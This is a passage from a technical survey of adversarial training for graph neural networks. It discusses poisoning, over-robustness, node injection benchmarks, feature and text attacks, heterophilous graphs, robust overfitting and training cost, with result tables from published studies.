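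Fine-tuning removes even the limit r. Suppose robust pre-training had removed the fragile feature from the embedding in the earlier example, where the sturdy feature was right 90% of the time and the fragile one was always right. A classifier on the frozen embedding would score 90% with or without an attack. Fine-tuning on clean labels would push the encoder to recover the fragile feature, since this raises clean accuracy to 100%, and accuracy under attack could drop to zero. Adversarial training would have to continue during fine-tuning to prevent this.

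Prompting adapts a pre-trained model without changing its weights. For a GNN, the prompt can be a trainable vector added to the node features. Adversarial graph prompting, introduced in January 2026, applies adversarial training during prompting. Unlike pre-training, this step has labels, so the classification loss can guide the attack.

How much a prompt can protect a frozen encoder depends on the prompt's form. In the toy example, a false edge lowers the node's average from 0.267 to -0.175. Adding the same prompt p to every node's feature changes these averages to 0.267 + p and -0.175 + p, so the edge still lowers the average by 0.442. A prompt of 0.2 would keep this node in class A, but only by shifting the boundary, which would misclassify class B nodes with averages between -0.2 and 0. A shared prompt can reduce the change caused by the edge only if the encoder is nonlinear, for example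 by pushing a ReLU unit's input below zero so that its output stays at zero. Separate prompts for each node are more flexible because they could raise the false neighbour's feature, but they would have to be trained before the attacker chooses that neighbour.

An adaptive test of a prompted model should give the attacker both the encoder and the prompt. An attacker without the prompt may still have most of the model, because developers often publish pre-trained weights. An attack computed on the published encoder is then much closer to an adaptive attack than one transferred from an unrelated GCN.

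## Attacks and conditions the training did not cover

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss over a chosen set of altered graphs, Φ(G). Even if the training attack always found the worst graph in that set, the objective would not cover graphs outside it. An attacker can leave the set by exceeding the training budget, which nearly eliminated the advantage of Xu and colleagues' GCN trained with a 5% budget. A larger training budget would fix that, but would not help if the graph at the centre of the set is itself corrupt or if the attacker alters something that training held fixed.

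### Poisoned training graphs

In a poisoning attack, the defender never sees the clean graph G and has to train on the altered graph G̃. The objective becomes

min_θ max_(G′ in Φ(G̃)) L(θ, G′)

so the model learns to be stable around the attacker's graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that this could reinforce the attack, but they offer no experiment.

The argument is stronger for some nodes than for others. Suppose the attacker adds the toy node's false edge before training, which changes the node's average from 0.267 to -0.175. If the node is labelled A in the training data, that label is still correct, and training pushes the model to predict A despite the edge. The clean graph also belongs to Φ(G̃) if the training budget is at least as large as the attacker's, because the training attack could undo every change. Local caps can prevent this. If an attacker deletes two of a node's four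 edges, a cap of half the remaining degree allows the training attack to restore only one of them.

Adversarial training can reinforce a wrong prediction for an unlabelled node. A first model trained on G̃ may wrongly put the toy node in class B. Self-training then uses B as the node's label, and adversarial training trains the model to predict B on every graph in Φ(G̃), including the one without the false edge. In Xu and colleagues' objective for Cora, 2,568 of the 2,708 nodes have guessed labels. VAT has the same problem because it trains the model to keep its prediction on the given graph when that graph is perturbed.

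Two unsupervised methods from the previous section, ARIEL and RDGI, were trained on poisoned graphs. ARIEL mostly did better than its baseline and RDGI mostly did worse than its own, so these results don't show whether supervised training on edge changes reinforces poisoning.

An adaptive test would take an extremely large amount of computation. Gosch and colleagues train for up to 3,000 epochs and run a new 20-step attack in all but the first ten, or almost 60,000 attack steps. A poisoning attack that differentiates through training would have to repeat those steps in every round, so 200 rounds would take about 12 million. A first check that needs less computation would use the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues collected from their own attacks and proposed as a "unit test" for new defences. Passing it would prove little, but failing it would show that adversarial training doesn't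 protect against poisoning.

The simplest remedy is to train on an older copy of the graph that nobody has tampered with. Many evasion tests assume such a copy exists. Without one, adversarial training has no trustworthy graph to start from.

### When the right answer changes

Adversarial training also assumes that the correct class stays the same throughout Φ(G). This is usually safe for images, since a tiny change to the pixels doesn't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. But replacing all of a paper's citations might well change its most likely topic, in which case a model that still predicts the old topic is wrong.

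Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) call this over-robustness in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, and define it using a reference classifier g, whose answers are taken as correct. Suppose a model f agrees with g about a node on the clean graph.

- The altered graph is an adversarial example if g keeps its answer and f changes.
- It is an over-robust example if g changes its answer and f doesn't.

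A model that puts every node in class A has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an alteration changes g's output from A to B.

Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for Cora, so the researchers generated graphs for which they could calculate one. They built each graph one node at a time.

1. Flip a fair coin to choose the node's class.
2. Draw 21 features from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, whose centre depends on the class. The two centres are a distance K apart.
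3. Link the node to each earlier node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives a typical node about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, similar to Cora.

Since the generating process is known, Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier for a node added to a labelled graph. If a of its neighbours belong to class A and b to class B, the log-odds in favour of A are approximately

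1.44 (a - b) + e

where 1.44 is the logarithm of 0.63/0.15 and e is the evidence from the node's own features. For a node in class A, e has a mean of K²/2 and a standard deviation of K.

With K = 1 and e = 0.5, a node with three neighbours, all in class A, has log-odds of 4.8 for class A, or a probability of 99%. Adding three edges to class B nodes reduces this probability to 62%, and a fourth reduces it to 28%. The best prediction is then B, so a model that still predicts A is over-robust.

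The last five columns of the table give the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes when an attacker links them to the stated number of nodes from the other class.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with edges | 1 edge | 2 edges | 4 edges | As many as the degree | Degree plus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 100 |
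| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

When a classifier relies more on the edges, fewer edge changes are needed to change which answer is correct. Capping changes at half a node's degree, as in LR-BCD, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, the two changes allowed by the cap can remove its majority. The answer then depends on the node's features, which at K = 1 point to the wrong class 31% of the time.

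### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness in a trained model by counting how many edge changes its predictions withstand, first in total and then only up to the point where the best classifier changes its answer. If a prediction withstands four changes but the best classifier changes its answer at the third, only the first two count as useful, and half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

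In one test, ordinarily trained GNNs were attacked with a budget equal to each node's degree. One attack, weak by design, linked the target to the nodes from the other class whose features were closest to its own. The best classifier uses the new neighbours' labels, so it treats each one as full evidence against the target's original class. A GCN receives only their features, which resemble the target's, so its prediction hardly changes. At K = 0.5, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness against this attack was over-robustness. Against Nettack, which searches for damaging edges, the share was still 11.4%.

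A network that does not use edges is unaffected by any edge change, so it is perfectly robust within the budget. Over-robustness made up 43% of its robustness under the weak attack at K = 0.1 and 19.2% under Nettack at K = 2.

Adversarial training pushes a model in that direction. GPRGNN trained with only a global budget came to rely much less on neighbouring nodes, so it should be more over-robust than the ordinary model. This is an inference, because the synthetic-graph experiments did not include adversarially trained models. Repeating them with GPRGNN before and after adversarial training would test this inference.

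On Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN kept most of its predictions even after an attacker added several times as many edges to a node as it originally had. For nodes with a single neighbour, the prediction withstood a median of more than ten added edges. Much of this may be over-robustness, but nobody can say how much without knowing the best possible classifier.

### Label propagation as a remedy

The proposed remedy is to let the model use the known labels of a node's neighbours. Label propagation does this by repeating the update

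F ← α S F + (1 - α) Y

where S is the degree-scaled adjacency matrix, here without the added 1s on the diagonal, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Each row of Y holds a node's known class or, for an unlabelled node, the GNN's predicted probabilities. Each row of F ends up as a blend of the node's own entry in Y and the entries of nodes around it.

At K = 0.5, adding this step to the GCN reduced the share of over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. It often also improved resistance to genuine adversarial examples. On Cora-ML, it lowered the extreme values of robustness while accuracy stayed about the same. It has not yet been tested as a correction for adversarially trained models.

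Using this definition of robustness, Gosch and colleagues prove that robustness and accuracy don't conflict when a model classifies a newly added node. The best classifier makes the fewest errors on clean data, and it has no adversarial or over-robust examples because it is also the reference that defines the true class. This result is consistent with the earlier example of the sturdy and the fragile feature, though the two seem to conflict. If an attacker flips the fragile feature, the best classifier changes its answer, so the true class changes too. The model that relies on the fragile feature is therefore correct, and the one that relies on the sturdy feature is over-robust.

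Using the best classifier as the standard for robustness is questionable for many attacks, because that classifier treats every edge as if it had arisen naturally and so counts the attacker's edges as real evidence. When a fraudster buys fake followers, the account is as fraudulent as before, and a model that keeps its answer is right. The standard fits better when the node itself has changed. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account and tries to stay undetected, and who benefits if the model keeps classifying the account as honest. The defender therefore has to decide which kind of change is more likely before judging whether extra robustness is good or bad.

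### New nodes

An attacker who can create accounts can add new nodes to the graph, which is called node injection, without changing any existing edge or feature. In the toy model, well-connected nodes had some protection because the graph might contain no node extreme enough to flip them. Node injection removes that limit because the attacker can choose the new node's features, within whatever range the system accepts.

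*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first standard test of this threat. An earlier competition, KDD Cup 2020, had used a transductive setting, where a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and so recognise the injected ones. The benchmark instead keeps the test nodes out of training. It rescales all features to between -1 and 1, restricts the features of injected nodes to a fixed range, and limits how many nodes the attacker may add and how many edges each may have. In its code example for Cora, the attacker may add 20 nodes with 20 edges each, or 400 edges in total, to a graph with 5,148 edges. All 20 injected nodes could connect to the same target. LR-BCD's local caps would forbid this, so training with LR-BCD doesn't cover this attack.

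The benchmark's adversarially trained models were trained against injected nodes. The table shows accuracy in percent on grb-aminer, a citation graph with 659,574 nodes. TDGIA is the strongest of the five injection attacks. TAGCN is a GNN whose layers combine information from nodes at several distances. Layer normalisation rescales each node's hidden values.

| Model | No attack | Random injection | TDGIA, all test nodes | TDGIA, low-degree nodes |
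| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 68.0 | 66.2 | 56.6 | 42.4 |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 68.5 | 67.5 | 59.7 | 43.9 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 59.5 |
| RGCN | 65.9 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 56.1 |
| RGCN, adversarial training | 65.8 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 56.8 |
| TAGCN, layer normalisation | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 54.6 |
| TAGCN, adversarial training | 67.1 | 66.4 | 57.2 | 49.6 |

Adversarial training raised GAT's accuracy under TDGIA by 11.1 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. The gain was 17.1 points for low-degree nodes but only 0.8 for high-degree nodes, which the attack barely affected. RGCN gained 1.6 points. The adversarially trained TAGCN still lost ten points under attack, both overall and on low-degree nodes, and was slightly less accurate than the version with layer normalisation. For some models, accuracy varied a lot between attack runs,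 with standard deviations of 6.8 points for the ordinary GAT and 5.0 for the adversarially trained TAGCN.

These figures overstate robustness, because attackers compute the injected nodes on a substitute model. Under another attack, SPEIT, the trained GAT scored 68.04%, slightly more than the 67.93% it scored without an attack. SPEIT didn't reduce accuracy, so 68.04% can't be close to the worst case. Zheng and colleagues warn that a defence shouldn't depend on staying secret. Running TDGIA directly on the trained GAT would be a much better test.

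Foth and colleagues later ran adaptive injection attacks on Graphormer, but they too trained the model on the kind of injection they tested. Neither study shows whether a model trained only on edge changes between existing nodes would resist injected nodes. Ngo and colleagues criticise the 2021 benchmark for omitting poisoning and attacks on single nodes, but their own benchmark excludes adversarial training.

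### Changed features after training on edges

Training against edge changes can make a model easier to attack through the features, because it makes the model rely more on each node's own data.

To flip the toy node's class under the plain average, an attacker has to lower the node's own feature by more than 0.8. The half-and-half model, which gives equal weight to the node's own feature and the neighbourhood average, withstood the false edge. But its output is 0.67 times the node's own feature plus 0.1, so lowering that feature from 0.2 by just over 0.35 is enough to flip the class. A model that ignored the edges completely would fail after a drop of 0.2. If the attacker changes a neighbour's feature instead, the required drop rises from 0.8 under the plain average to 1.4 under the half-and-half model. Resistance to edge changes therefore makes the model easier to attack for users who can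 edit their own profiles, and harder for an attacker who controls only neighbours.

Most other defences weren't designed to resist feature changes either. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, of the seven defences they attacked, only SVD-GCN was. In preliminary tests it was not much more robust than a GCN, even under feature attacks that weren't adapted to it.

The obvious remedy is to perturb edges and features together during training, as ARIEL does. This requires deciding how many feature changes are equivalent to one edge change, which Mujkanovic and colleagues leave open. They suggest comparing any such model with pure label propagation, which ignores features and so can't be misled by them. A network without edges serves the same purpose in tests of edge changes.

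### Random noise and changes over time

Ordinary errors do less damage than attacks, so a defence can prevent less. In the injection benchmark, random new nodes lowered the ordinary GAT's accuracy by 1.8 points and the adversarially trained GAT's by 0.2. With layer normalisation alone, the GAT's accuracy fell by 0.9 points and remained almost as high as the adversarially trained model's.

Distribution shift means that new data follow different patterns from the training data. In ogbn-arxiv, the test papers are more recent than the training papers. Edge-level adversarial training with LR-BCD lowered the clean accuracy of both APPNP and GPRGNN on these newer papers. To separate the effect of time from the general effect of adversarial training on accuracy, one would have to train the same models on a random split. FLAG, which perturbs features, slightly raised accuracy on the split by date,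 but it also lacks this comparison.

There is little reason to expect edge-level training to help with a shift in the features. If vocabulary changes over the years, the features of many nodes change together. The toy node's prediction flips when all three features in its neighbourhood drop by 0.3, and training on feature perturbations of that size would cover this case. But if a word has come to indicate a different topic, the correct label has changed, and training the model to keep its prediction makes it more likely to be wrong.

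### Nodes with text

The nodes of many graphs carry text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's posts, which a language model can turn into features. An attacker can then change the features by editing the text.

How much a text edit changes a node's features depends on the encoder. The features in ogbn-arxiv are averages of word vectors. Replacing one word in a 200-word abstract moves the average by only 1/200 of the distance between the two words' vectors, so training on small feature perturbations covers many edits. A language model reads each word in context, and adding a single "not" might move its output much further. In that case, a simple limit on the number of edited words does not limit the feature change.

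FLAG and GraphAT perturb the features after the text has been encoded, so their results don't show how a model responds to edited text. Hidden perturbations that stand in for changes to edges have the same limitation. One could test the response to edited text by editing real texts, encoding them again and checking how often the features change by more than the ε used in training. The edited texts should also go through the whole model, because the training search may have missed the direction of a change even when its size is within ε.

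### Graphs whose neighbours tend to differ

On graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, GPRGNN's learnable coefficients let it treat a neighbour's class as evidence against a node belonging to that class. Gosch and colleagues tested two such graphs, and adversarial training improved GPRGNN's robustness on both, but a model could do better using the node features alone.

The artificial graph uses the same generator as the over-robustness study, with K = 1.5 and the two edge probabilities swapped. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the ordinary and adversarially trained GPRGNN when the attacker may change 25% of the edges.

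| Graph | Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | LR-BCD | 59.6 | 67.0 |
| Artificial | PR-BCD | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| Squirrel | LR-BCD | 28.4 | 33.8 |
| Squirrel | PR-BCD | 15.3 | 28.9 |

At K = 1.5, the best classifier that ignores the edges is right 76.5% of the time. A trained network that ignores them would do slightly worse, but probably still better than the 67.0% of the adversarially trained GPRGNN. Even with 10% of the edges changed, which is half the training budget, GPRGNN scored 72.1% under LR-BCD. It could have ignored the edges by setting all but one of its coefficients to zero, so training failed to find a safer solution. That solution would be less accurate on the clean graph, where GPRGNN reaches 85.5%.

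The large measured gain on Squirrel under PR-BCD is uncertain because the trained model's score has a standard error of 9.1 points over three splits. Testing on more splits and comparing against a baseline network that doesn't use edges would show whether adversarial training is worth using on such graphs.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail on the kind of attack it covers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that image classifiers often become less robust on new images late in adversarial training, while their robustness on the training images keeps improving. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping training early prevented much of this loss of robustness and matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate training methods proposed by then.

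Gosch and colleagues use early stopping for GNNs. In each epoch, they attack all the validation nodes with the training attack and compute the loss on the altered graph. They stop training once this loss has not improved for 200 epochs. Checking the clean loss instead could miss a decline in robustness, since the model's clean accuracy may hold steady during that decline.

Because these experiments use early stopping, their final scores can't show whether robust overfitting occurs in GNNs. Testing for it would require plotting accuracy under attack, on both training and test nodes, over the full 3,000 epochs. The validation sets are also small, with 20 nodes per class. Citeseer's has 120 nodes in total, so each node changes accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, and a slow decline could be hard to spot.

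Unlike the memorisation in transductive tests, robust overfitting shows up in the scores on new data.

### Training cost and graph size

The search for damaging edges takes most of the training time. With a 20-step attack before each weight update, an epoch takes about 21 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training and three in FLAG. At Gosch and colleagues' ten seconds per epoch on ogbn-arxiv, a run of the full 3,000 epochs would take over eight hours. Early stopping can shorten this, but tuning the budget or other settings requires multiple runs.

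Memory was the main obstacle before block sampling, which cut the requirement on ogbn-arxiv from terabytes to under 20 GB.

Ogbn-arxiv is the largest graph on which Gosch and colleagues trained against edge changes. Zheng and colleagues trained against injected nodes on grb-aminer, which has almost four times as many nodes. PR-BCD has been used to attack graphs of up to 100 million nodes, but attacking a trained model once takes far less computation than running a new attack in every training epoch.

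Training can be made to use less computation, but each way of doing this may weaken the training attack. Foth and colleagues updated the weights after every attack step, and Yang and colleagues replaced the search with a generator. Gosch and colleagues kept the search short and multiplied LR-BCD's step size by 20 to compensate. A fair way to compare the methods would be to train with each for the same amount of time, then attack all the resulting models with a much longer search.
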